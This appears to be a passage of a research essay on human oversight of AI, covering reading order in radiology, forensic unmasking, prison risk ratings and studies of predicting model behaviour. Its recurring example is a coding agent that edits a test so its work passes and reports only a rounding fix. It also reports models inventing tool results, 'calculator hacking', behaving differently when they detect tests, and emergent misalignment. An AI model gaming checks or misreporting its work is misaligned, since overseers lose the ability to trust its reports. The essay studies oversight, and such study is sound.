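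A fairer test has the same radiologists read the same scans in both modes. AuntMinnie's *Lung CAD performs best as second reader* reports that a team at the University of Verona found the highest hit rate in second-reader mode, but with significantly longer reading times. Even this test can mislead if everyone uses the modes in the same order. In *Comparison of sensitivity and reading time for the use of computer-aided detection* (Beyer, Zierott and colleagues, 2007), four radiologists read 50 scans in concurrent mode and later in second-reader mode. A Taiwanese study used second-reader mode first and concurrent mode eight weeks later. Practice with the software, or memory of the scans, would favour whichever mode was used later.

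### Veterinary radiologists who answered first

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested whether it matters when radiologists see an AI's assessment. Nineteen radiologists at a pet healthcare company each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible abnormalities. Eleven saw the AI's assessment alongside the X-ray. The other eight recorded provisional diagnoses before seeing it and could then revise them.

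| | AI shown at once | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Reported an abnormality that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Correct on the least disputed abnormalities when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Correct on the least disputed abnormalities when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Correct overall | 91% | 90% |
| Images on which they found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

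The pattern resembles the meal experiment's, with less copying of the AI's mistakes and slightly less benefit from its correct answers. The differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure here because only 7% of the possible abnormalities were present. Someone who reported nothing would have been right 93% of the time, more often than either group. The two groups missed nearly the same share of real abnormalities (16% and 17%).

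The AI's flags clearly influenced the radiologists who saw them from the start. The software flagged an abnormality when its confidence reached 60%. Among these radiologists, the share reporting an abnormality rose 28 percentage points, from 20% just below the threshold to 48% just above it. Among those who answered before seeing the flags, it rose 15 points, from 25% to 40%. This second group rarely changed their answers after seeing the flags, so most of their increase probably reflects clearer signs in the images. The 13-point difference between the two increases is a rough estimate of the flags' effect.

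Members of the public in the courtroom experiment lost most of the advantage of judging first once they saw the AI's verdict. The radiologists, by contrast, revised only 70 of 10,560 provisional diagnoses. These 70 were about 5% of the diagnoses that conflicted with the AI. Revising so few kept the radiologists' judgements independent, but it also wasted advice from a system that was right 94% of the time.

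Answering first may also have made radiologists less inclined to consult a colleague. When they saw a critical abnormality that the AI had not flagged, those who had answered first wanted a second opinion in 9% of cases, compared with 22% for those shown the AI's assessment at once. The difference is uncertain because the groups were small and some radiologists never asked for a second opinion, but it is another reason not to rely on reviewers to ask for one. Breast screening programmes do not depend on reviewers asking, because two radiologists typically read each mammogram independently and a disagreement goes to arbitration, according to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*.

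### Forensic examiners who study the trace first

Forensic examiners often decide whether a trace from a crime scene, such as a smudged fingerprint, came from a particular suspect. An examiner who has already seen the suspect's print may start to find its features in the smudge. This contributed to an error in 2004, when the FBI wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. *Biased and Biasing* quotes an account that links the FBI Laboratory's later emphasis on a fixed sequence partly to official findings of circular reasoning in the case.

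In linear sequential unmasking, the forensic examiner analyses and documents the trace before seeing the suspect's sample. An expanded version covers other evidence. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that experts should receive only information relevant to their task, starting with the most objective, most relevant and least biasing. For example, a handwriting expert studies the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting.

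The examiner commits after seeing the evidence, so their judgement isn't a forecast. The billing reviewer could do the same by reading the changed files and writing down what the agent did to each one before opening the agent's closing message. This would help a reviewer who couldn't fix the rounding bug, and would draw their attention to the edited test. It would take longer than writing "2%", because the reviewer would have to read every changed file.

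There is good evidence that outside information can sway forensic experts, which is the problem sequential unmasking addresses. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which fingerprint examiners judged prints for a second time, now believing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. They changed 17% of their earlier judgements. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. These results don't show how many errors sequential unmasking prevents. Measuring that would require examiners to work with and without the procedure on samples whose true source the researchers knew.

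Critics object that context makes forensic decisions more accurate, since a match is more likely to be real if, for instance, the suspect has confessed. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a reply by Bill Thompson, who modelled how forensic decisions affect convictions. He showed that when irrelevant information lowers the examiner's threshold for declaring a match, the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly. One reason for concern is that a court may count a confession twice, treating it and a matching print as separate evidence even though the confession helped persuade the examiner that the prints matched.

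Thompson's model shows what can happen but doesn't estimate how often it does. The objection is also stronger when the context is relevant to the task. A billing reviewer needs to see the specification and the company's rules on changing tests, so the company should delay only the agent's own account of its work.

### Officials who confirm a prison-risk rating

Catalan prisons use RisCanvi in a different order. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* explains that staff interview inmates every six months and enter their assessments of up to 43 risk factors before a formula rates each inmate's risk as low, medium or high. About 100 "validators" then decide whether the rating fits the information. The rating informs decisions about parole and temporary release.

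Agudo and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that officials disagreed with the RisCanvi algorithm in only 3.2% of cases. A Catalan justice official told AlgorithmWatch that officials' judgements matched the algorithm's in at least 95% of cases. Agudo and colleagues treat the low rate of disagreement as a sign of excessive compliance, because only 18% of the inmates RisCanvi classed as high risk reoffended.

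However, the 18% is weaker evidence against RisCanvi than it seems. A 2014 official report put the tool's hit rate at 77% and its false-alarm rate at 43%. Combined with the 18%, those figures imply about 11% of inmates reoffended. When an event is that rare, most warnings will be wrong even if the tool is useful. An official who confirmed a high rating may have agreed that the inmate was riskier than most without expecting them to reoffend.

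Such close agreement can also have innocent causes. The staff's own assessments go into the formula, so its rating partly reflects what they already think. Castillo Ocaranza, who has researched the tool, reports that it is about as accurate as human experts. The 3.2% figure therefore can't show whether officials agree with RisCanvi or merely defer to it. If validators recorded their own rating before seeing the algorithm's, the prison service could count how often they changed their minds and in which direction.

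Logs of how often people approve an AI agent's actions are hard to interpret for the same reason. If 2% of a coding agent's changes deserve rejection, a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of them and a reviewer who never read anything would approve 100%. Inserting a few changes known to be bad would show whether a reviewer catches them.

Professionals don't always follow an algorithm. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a randomised field experiment in selective college admissions. Showing staff a more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the models behind the scores disagreed substantially. Because the score shown was chosen at random, this is better evidence about reliance than how often staff agreed with the algorithm.

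### Loan officers who decided before seeing the recommendation

In the field experiment in *The Power of Disagreement* (2026), loan evaluators recorded their own decision on each application before seeing an algorithm's recommendation, then made a final decision. The final decisions were better than the evaluators' first decisions or the algorithm's recommendations alone, both at approving good applicants and at rejecting bad ones.

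According to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, the loan officers were encouraged to evaluate the algorithm's recommendations critically. The researchers varied how much information evaluators had about the applicant and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. Every evaluator decided before seeing the recommendation, so the experiment can't show whether deciding first helped.

Tian Lu, one of the researchers, told ASU News that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the gains came from a small number of cases in which evaluators corrected its mistakes. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. Evaluators were most likely to overrule the algorithm at the right time when its reasons seemed to contradict each other. Seeing the reasons increased the benefit of working with the algorithm when evaluators had plenty of information about the applicant, but reduced it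 when they had little.

A billing reviewer could look for similar contradictions, such as when the agent's closing message mentions only a rounding fix but the list of changed files includes a test. The reviewer doesn't need a forecast to do this and can do it only after seeing the agent's output.

Lu's research page, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, summarises another field experiment, at a Chinese environmental technology firm. Showing the AI's recommendations only to managers led buyers to put in more effort. Showing them directly to buyers reduced their effort and ultimately raised costs. When only managers saw the recommendations, buyers knew that a manager could compare their work with the AI's, so monitoring may have mattered more than independence. A company could test a version of this by giving the agent's closing message only to the second reader.

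### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act does not require overseers to judge a case before seeing the machine's output. Besides the duty concerning automation bias, Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to understand the system's limits and to disregard or reverse its output. The strictest rule on checking applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The people verifying the match may still see the system's answer before forming their own.

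Under the original Act, these duties would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this for many of those systems, to December 2027 at the latest, so companies may need to check which date now applies to theirs.

Martínez Cristóbal, who studied RisCanvi and a Spanish system for assessing the risk of gender violence, argues that the Act's requirement for human oversight is ineffective in practice. He attributes this to automation bias and to pressure on officials to be cautious. His evidence comes from laws, technical evaluations and institutional documents, so it can't show whether oversight would work better if officials recorded their own judgement before seeing the system's result. A company could adopt this practice to help meet Article 14, but that alone would not prove that its oversight was effective.

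### Time, defaults and late changes

Recording a first answer doesn't always take longer. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, the two groups averaged 189 and 191 seconds per X-ray, although times varied so much between individuals that the study could have missed a real difference. Radiologists who answered first still felt the AI sped up their work less.

The larger drawback may be that people lose some of the machine's help. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), three radiologists wrote reports either from scratch or by editing a simulated AI draft. Using the draft cut the median time from 573 to 435 seconds, though one of the three became slower on average. If a rule made radiologists write their own report before seeing the draft, they would lose most of that saving.

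People may also complete a form without thinking. In the X-ray experiment, every probability started at 0% and every diagnosis at "no". About three-quarters of the recorded probabilities were 0%, and the researchers couldn't tell whether radiologists were certain or had just left the default. A forecast form should therefore start blank and ask about only a few events, since filling in 33 blank boxes for every log would encourage careless answers.

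Staff do not always complete the forms. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 79% of the 7,302 people involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons between 2017 and 2022 had no valid RisCanvi assessment at the time, because staff had not done one or it had expired after six months. A company should count missing forecasts as well as wrong ones, especially if reviewers skip them when they are busiest. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that fatigue can also affect the review itself, as loan officers added less to an AI's recommendations when they were mentally tired.

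A system can lock the original entry and still let reviewers correct it. Fogliato and colleagues' software kept the provisional and final diagnoses separately, so they could tell that 47 of the 70 revisions added an abnormality that the AI had flagged. A company could likewise let reviewers add a dated correction beside the locked forecast.

The recorded times matter because people don't always make their judgement before seeing the machine's result. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), a study of scans for blood clots in the lungs, tracked how often radiologists had already opened a case when the AI's alert arrived. Hospital software can record this automatically, but opening a scan first doesn't prove that the radiologist had reached a conclusion.

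### Why before-and-after comparisons are weak evidence

Workplaces often judge a new procedure by comparing results before and after they introduce it. *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection* (Geppert, Asgharzadeh and colleagues, 2024) includes one such comparison from South Korean lung screening, with 1,821 people screened before the software was introduced and 4,666 afterwards. The two groups were different people screened at different times, so any difference in results could come from the patients, the radiologists' growing experience or the software. The comparison also does not test the effect of recording a judgement first, because the radiologists saw the software's marks from the start.

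In second-reader mode, radiologists read a scan on their own, then see the software's advice and look at the scan again. If they find more cancers this way, the second look alone might explain it. To tell these effects apart, a hospital would need to compare them with a group that read every scan twice without the software, and another that saw the software's marks from the start.

A software company would face the same problem if it introduced forecasts in the month it switched to a new agent. Even a new prompt could distort the comparison, since Zhong and colleagues sharply reduced cheating by changing the prompt. Comparing reviewers who choose to forecast with those who don't would be no better, because the volunteers may already be more careful.

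The loan experiment shows that researchers can vary a procedure during real work. A company could randomly assign incoming logs to different review orders while keeping the agent, the reviewers and the time allowed the same. As with scoring forecasts, someone would have to check a random sample from each group thoroughly, including logs the reviewers had passed.

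## Studies and records of people predicting what an AI model will do

People in a few experiments have made behaviour forecasts, rather than the first answers that the loan officers and radiologists gave. They guess what a model will output, then see the output and decide what to do about it. Researchers, software developers and AI companies have also written down forecasts about AI before the results arrived. Most of this evidence concerns how accurate the forecasts were. These studies rarely include a comparison group that made no forecasts, so it is harder to tell whether forecasting made anyone a better judge of what came next.

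### Guessing a model's price for an apartment

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with help from a simple pricing model. Some saw the model's formula, and others saw only the price it produced. The formula used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same model prices.

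In the first experiment, 998 people had the model and 252 did not. For each of 12 apartments, those with the model guessed what price it would give, saw the model's price, and then made their own estimate. The model's formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it overpriced the last two apartments, which were a one-bedroom with two bathrooms and a one-bedroom with three bathrooms that the researchers had invented.

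People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing the model's prices. But on ordinary apartments, they followed those prices no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-fact model. Following them would have made their estimates more accurate. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw a formula corrected the inflated price less than people who didn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, had the same results.

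Guessing the model's output well was therefore not associated with catching its large mistake. The comparison is between groups, so it can't show whether the best individual guessers were more or less likely to catch it. The groups that saw a formula included both the best guessers (two facts) and the worst (eight facts), which suggests that something other than guessing skill was responsible for the result.

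Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the formula gave people a lot to take in, so they overlooked the odd layout. The other is that people were influenced by their own guess of the model's price, which stayed on the screen while they made their estimate. Those who understood the formula guessed a high price, which may have pulled their estimate up. Those who hadn't seen the formula seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed too low and had a more sensible number in front of them.

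If the second explanation is right, some people judged the apartment more accurately because their forecast was wrong. A reviewer who knows how an agent usually behaves might correctly predict that it will change the expected invoice total, feel no surprise when it does, and approve the edit. A forecast form could guard against this with separate questions about what the agent will do and whether that would be acceptable.

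The guess can't fully explain this, because in the fourth experiment 800 people estimated prices without guessing the model's price, and those who saw the formula still corrected its mistakes less. Half the participants also saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning led people to correct the model more, and among those who saw it, there was no clear difference between people who saw the formula and people who didn't. The warning worked like a flag rule, but the researchers who wrote it already knew which apartments were unusual.

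In the third experiment, about 1,000 people priced all 12 apartments before they knew they would get any help. This time, seeing the formula did not make people worse at correcting the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that pricing an apartment unaided made people look at it properly, and they recommend testing this. Their own experiments don't test it, because they did not randomly assign people to answer before or after seeing the model.

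In a pilot for that experiment, people priced each apartment just before seeing the model's price for it. The first answers of those who had seen the two-fact formula were already closer to the model's price, apparently because they had absorbed the formula from earlier apartments. A reviewer who has read one agent's work for months may also give first answers that are less independent than they look.

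### How well people predict language models

Most overseers don't have a simple formula for the model they are checking. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) measured how much prediction depends on understanding an algorithm's objective. Participants whose understanding fully matched the real objective predicted the algorithm's behaviour with 97.5% accuracy. In the conditions designed to make the objective easy to grasp, 61% of participants had a full or close match, compared with fewer than 1% in the other conditions. People could predict the behaviour once they understood the objective, but they seldom worked it out when it was unfamiliar.

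People have been only moderately good at predicting language models' answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question and the answer given by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The volunteers predicted its answer to a related question, first without and then with the model's explanation of its original answer. They were right 61% of the time without the explanation and 63% with it. If the roughly 700 predictions in each round were independent, this difference could easily be due to chance. The volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5.

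Accuracy also depended heavily on the type of question. When the second question only changed a word such as "all" to "some", people predicted the answer correctly 82% of the time without an explanation. When it reversed an assumption in the original, they were right 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible but irrelevant detail in the explanation. Many coding agents write a plan before they start work, and reading it before forecasting may raise a reviewer's confidence more than their accuracy.

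People also generalise from what they have just seen a model do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected almost 19,000 examples of how people do this. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then change the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people kept their estimate. When they changed it, they sometimes generalised wrongly. For example, people who saw a model calculate an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but the model then got the arithmetic wrong.

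Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to imitate these judgements and compared its predictions with the real answers of eight AI models. The predictions matched GPT-4's answers best, scoring 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1 when right and wrong answers counted equally. They then weighted the score for a cautious user, who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure that it is right. On this score GPT-4 came last (0.379), behind the much weaker Alpaca (0.392). People had seen GPT-4 succeed on some questions and expected too much of it on others.

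The gap between 0.379 and 0.392 is small, and both models are now far out of date. But reviewers may be tempted to generalize in the same way. After watching an agent fix a difficult concurrency bug, a reviewer may predict that it will handle a rounding error honestly, although success at the first task is little evidence about the second. The survey also recorded people's expectations before and after they saw an answer, but it had no comparison group that skipped the first estimate, so we can't tell whether writing one down improved the second.

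### Grading an evaluator's predictions

If people predict models this unevenly, a regulator may want to know how well the people vouching for a model can predict it. Chan proposes prediction evaluations, which would measure this by grading a team's forecasts of further test results. In his main example, the regulator writes tests of the same general kind as the developer's own, perhaps with more varied inputs, and describes them in detail to the developer. The developer's staff then predict the results in a monitored room where they can't run the model.

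Choosing a pass mark is difficult because, when cheating is rare, a team could score well above 50% on yes-or-no questions by writing "no" every time. Chan suggests a comparison group of people who know only basic facts, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it. A team that can't beat that group probably doesn't understand its model very well. He also suggests grading teams' reasons, which would make it harder to pass by always giving the cautious answer.

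Chan questions whether predictions are worth the effort when a developer could run more tests instead. This objection is most persuasive where another thousand runs cost a few dollars. Predictions would be more useful where tests are expensive or dangerous. They also provide information about the team, which matters in situations that no test covers.

Chan was also unsure how feasible it is to predict a model's behaviour without running it. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested AI forecasters, rather than people, on a difficult version of this task. Its benchmark has more than 5,000 questions about whether further training on a particular dataset will make a particular model noticeably worse in some way, such as more deceptive or more flattering. Leading AI models did poorly when simply asked for a probability. On a set of cases split evenly between yes and no, GPT-5.6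 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%.

A more structured method did better. An AI auditor read the training data and rated how strongly and how broadly it encouraged misbehaviour. A formula then combined those ratings with how often each kind of misbehaviour had appeared in the past and how prone the model already was to it. This method had a Brier score of 0.134. Predicting 22% every time, which was about the share of test cases that turned out badly, would have scored about 0.172.

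This is one of the few studies in which forecasting work helped with a later judgement. When the researchers gave the auditor's ratings to an AI classifier, it found harmful training examples that it had missed without them. Removing flagged examples from a real dataset usually made models behave better on multiple-choice tests, though the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear. But the help came from the content of the ratings, and nobody tested whether committing to a probability first makes a classifier or a person more observant.

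### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, contains the most thorough record of forecasts about a released model. The researchers estimate how often a new model will misbehave once the public is using it. They take real ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, from users who allow this use of their data, and remove identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the rate of each kind is the forecast. After release, the same graders count misbehaviour in real conversations with the new model.

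For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the results that would test the forecasts until 21 April, so both sets were made without knowledge of the outcome. The team also applied the method retrospectively to three earlier models.

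Such forecasts can be used to tell whether a problem will get better or worse. The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's older method, which used prompts that had previously caused trouble. They tested both on disallowed content, such as hate or extremism, in cases where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, and the older method did so in 7.

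Most of those 13 cases come from the earlier releases, when the outcomes were already known. Only four concern GPT-5.4, and the simulation got all four right, while the older prompts got two. In three of their six misses, the older prompts produced no extremist content from any of the models, so they gave no direction. In the other 10 cases, the older prompts were right in 7 and the simulation in 9, so the simulation still looks better, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

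Forecasting the actual rates was harder. These selected GPT-5.4 forecasts, given as rates per 100,000 replies, include some of the best and the worst.

| Behaviour | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing results from tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
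| Stating as fact what its own reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of the first behaviour tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. For the last behaviour, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking, the simulation predicted a large fall, but the rate more than tripled. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

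Williams and colleagues had preregistered three hypotheses. One was that the simulation would beat the assumption that nothing would change from the previous model, but it did not. The scoring rule penalises a forecast for how improbable it made the actual count, as Shannon surprise does. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, mainly because of the last two rows of the table. It came closer to the true rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed a lot but in only 3 of the 9 that changed little, and nobody knows in advance which categories will change.

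The team also hypothesized that the simulation would beat rate estimates based on the older prompts. After they corrected an error in those estimates, the simulation did so in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), down from 8 of 9 (p = 0.006). They found the error only after seeing the outcomes, so they no longer treat the result as a confirmed prediction. A separate copying mistake had also made the simulation look better against the no-change assumption. Because the original forecasts were on file, readers can see both corrections and how each affected the conclusions.

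The remaining hypothesis was that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in ChatGPT conversations at a rate of about 0.003% or more. An automated audit of roughly 700,000 real conversations found none, as predicted. This hypothesis is the closest in the study to the billing reviewer's "something else" line. Behaviour at that rate should appear about 20 times in the sample, with only about a 1-in-200 chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. But the result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the test assumes that the audit never overlooks a new kind of behaviour that appears at least 10 times. If the audit cannot detect some kind of misbehaviour, a larger sample will not help. The evidence for the assumption is a single retrospective success, in which the audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out.

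A procedure produced the numerical forecasts, so they are little evidence of how well a person would have guessed. The team also didn't test whether having forecasts made anyone at OpenAI more alert to problems after release. The record did help the team find out what was wrong with the method. They had GPT-5.4 reply again to conversations with its own users and compared the new replies with the original ones. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulated setting and the real one. Without those differences, no forecast would have been wrong by a factor of more than about 2.5. The researchers have since fixed the part they suspect caused most of the problem. A reviewer whose forecasts are repeatedly wrong could also find flaws in their method, but only by investigating the errors rather than just scoring them.

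Outside evaluators could copy much of the method without OpenAI's private data. When the researchers used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their typical forecast was off by a factor of about 2.4, compared with 1.8 when they used recent private conversations. With the public data, they correctly predicted which of two models would behave better about 64% of the time.

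### When a model can tell it is being tested

A forecast based on test results may fail because the model behaves differently outside the test. To see how recognisable tests are, Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2 to separate copies of the same model and asked whether each came from a test or real use. For each kind of conventional test, the copies classed at least 98.9% of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

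A model may be able to recognise a test without thinking about it while working. In one group of tests designed to reveal scheming, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning that it was being evaluated in 27% of transcripts, compared with 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. A monitor also judged that this awareness affected the model's decisions more often in the tests than in the simulations. An evaluator who has learned to forecast results on such tests may therefore have learned how the model acts when it suspects it is being tested. Forecasts should name the setting, because a 2% rate in a test suite and a 2% rate in customers' code are different predictions.

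Coding agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files, servers and the results of earlier commands. Running an unreleased agent on real systems could cause the harm being forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had another AI model imitate the agent's tools, drawing on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used the company's coding agent. With no extra help, the imitation fooled an AI judge 11.6% of the time. When it also had the original session, a copy of the code from that point, records of past commands and read-only network access, it fooled the judge 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the judge were guessing. A company could use such a simulation to give its reviewers a starting rate for a new agent before any real logs exist.

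### Behaviour too rare to appear in a sample

Simulation cannot directly forecast misbehaviour that doesn't occur in the sample. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing it, but the failure might still occur every few days in a product with millions of users.

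One remedy is to oversample the situations in which the failure is more likely and then correct for the oversampling. Suppose that 1% of billing tasks include a contradictory specification, and that the agent deletes records in one in 1,000 of those tasks and never in others. The overall rate is one in 100,000, so a random sample of 10,000 tasks would probably contain no deletions. If the company instead tests 10,000 tasks with contradictory specifications, it should see about 10. Multiplying the rate in that sample by 1% gives an estimate of the overall rate. The estimate will be too low if the agent also deletes records in a situation that nobody thought to sample.

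Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) took another approach in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimated the probability that each of a set of requests would produce a harmful reply, even when that reply almost never appeared. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as they tried more requests. By extending the trend, they could forecast risks for up to about 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. This method also assumes that future requests resemble the tested ones, and a new tool or a determined attacker could easily make that assumption false.

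Both methods need many runs and some statistics, so they suit evaluators better than reviewers. An individual reviewer has little basis for estimating the chance of a one-in-10-million event and would do better to get such rates from an evaluation team.

### A result that surprised researchers

Emergent misalignment is one of the few AI safety results with a record of how surprising experts found it beforehand. Researchers trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws and not to mention them. The model then gave dangerous advice and sometimes praised Nazis in conversations that had nothing to do with code. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, one of the researchers, says he knows of no theory that had predicted this.

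Before publishing the emergent misalignment findings, Evans's team surveyed other researchers who hadn't heard about them. In Evans's account, which thezvi quotes in *On Emergent Misalignment*, the respondents saw a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and rated how surprising each would be. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Evans calls it a little survey, and the quoted account doesn't give the number of respondents or their ratings.

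After the paper came out, a number of people on Twitter said the result was obvious. The survey is good evidence that it wasn't obvious to the field, but it doesn't show what any of these critics would have predicted, because they hadn't taken it. When Evans told one critic about the survey, the critic replied that he disagreed with the researchers who had been surprised. A record of predictions protects against hindsight bias only for the people whose predictions it includes, so a company that wants to know what its own reviewers expected has to ask each of them.

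Mixing real results with invented ones is useful because people can commit to an expectation without being told what happened, and they don't have to give probabilities. But the list suggests possibilities that respondents might never have thought of. Respondents who were surprised by a result even after seeing it listed would have been even less likely to come up with it unprompted.

As far as the published accounts show, the discovery did not depend on a forecast. Jan Betley, another of the researchers, explained that they had trained the models for an earlier project on whether models can describe their own learned behaviour. When they asked the models about their alignment with human values, the scores were oddly low, so they decided to find out whether the models really were misaligned. They found the wider change by asking a broad question and following up a strange answer, and a form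 with questions only about insecure code would not have covered it.

Evans describes a related surprise at Anthropic. The company used "helpful-only" models, trained to answer every request including dangerous ones, to measure what its models could do without safeguards. Some of them turned out to have malicious tendencies of their own, which Anthropic had not intended or noticed. Staff had not written down any expectation about this, so there is no way to tell whether doing so would have led them to check sooner.

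### Developers' time estimates and forecasts of AI progress

People can record a forecast, see what happens and still misjudge the result. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported an example in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

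The written forecasts exposed the error but did little to correct it. The developers had done every task themselves, but they hadn't kept a running comparison of their times with and without AI. A reviewer who predicts 2%, reads a hundred logs and never learns what a thorough check would have found is in the same position. Every developer in METR's trial made a forecast, so the trial can't show whether forecasting made their later estimates better or worse. They may even have remembered their forecasts and stuck to them.

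*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people also overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks. One group predicted how much time and effort a task would take with and without AI, and another group did the tasks. Using separate groups kept the predictions from affecting the work, but it also meant nobody could learn from their own mistake.

METR measured the slowdown with AI tools from early 2025. In February 2026 it released results from a follow-up that pointed towards a speed-up, but it considered them unreliable. Many developers had become so used to AI that they held back tasks from the study that they didn't want to do without it, and those were probably the tasks on which AI helped most. A company that let reviewers choose which logs to forecast would have a similar problem, because they might skip the ones they found hardest to predict.

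Forecasts of overall AI progress have tended to err in the opposite direction, by being too low. Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters (elite forecasters known from geopolitical tournaments) did worst. AI experts came closer but still expected too little, and company leaders expected slightly too much. Even Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September.

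Todd's scores show which way most people were wrong, and a forecaster can correct a consistent error more easily than a random one. The scores don't show whether the forecasters will do better next time. The forecasts were also not independent tests of skill, because AI improved faster than expected and this made many of them wrong at once. Reviewers' forecasts can be wrong together in the same way when a company switches to a more capable agent. If the old agent edited tests in 2% of logs and the new one does so in 6%, everyone who relied on the old rate will look overconfident in the same week. The company should therefore score forecasts separately for each version of the agent before it decides which reviewers are good at forecasting.
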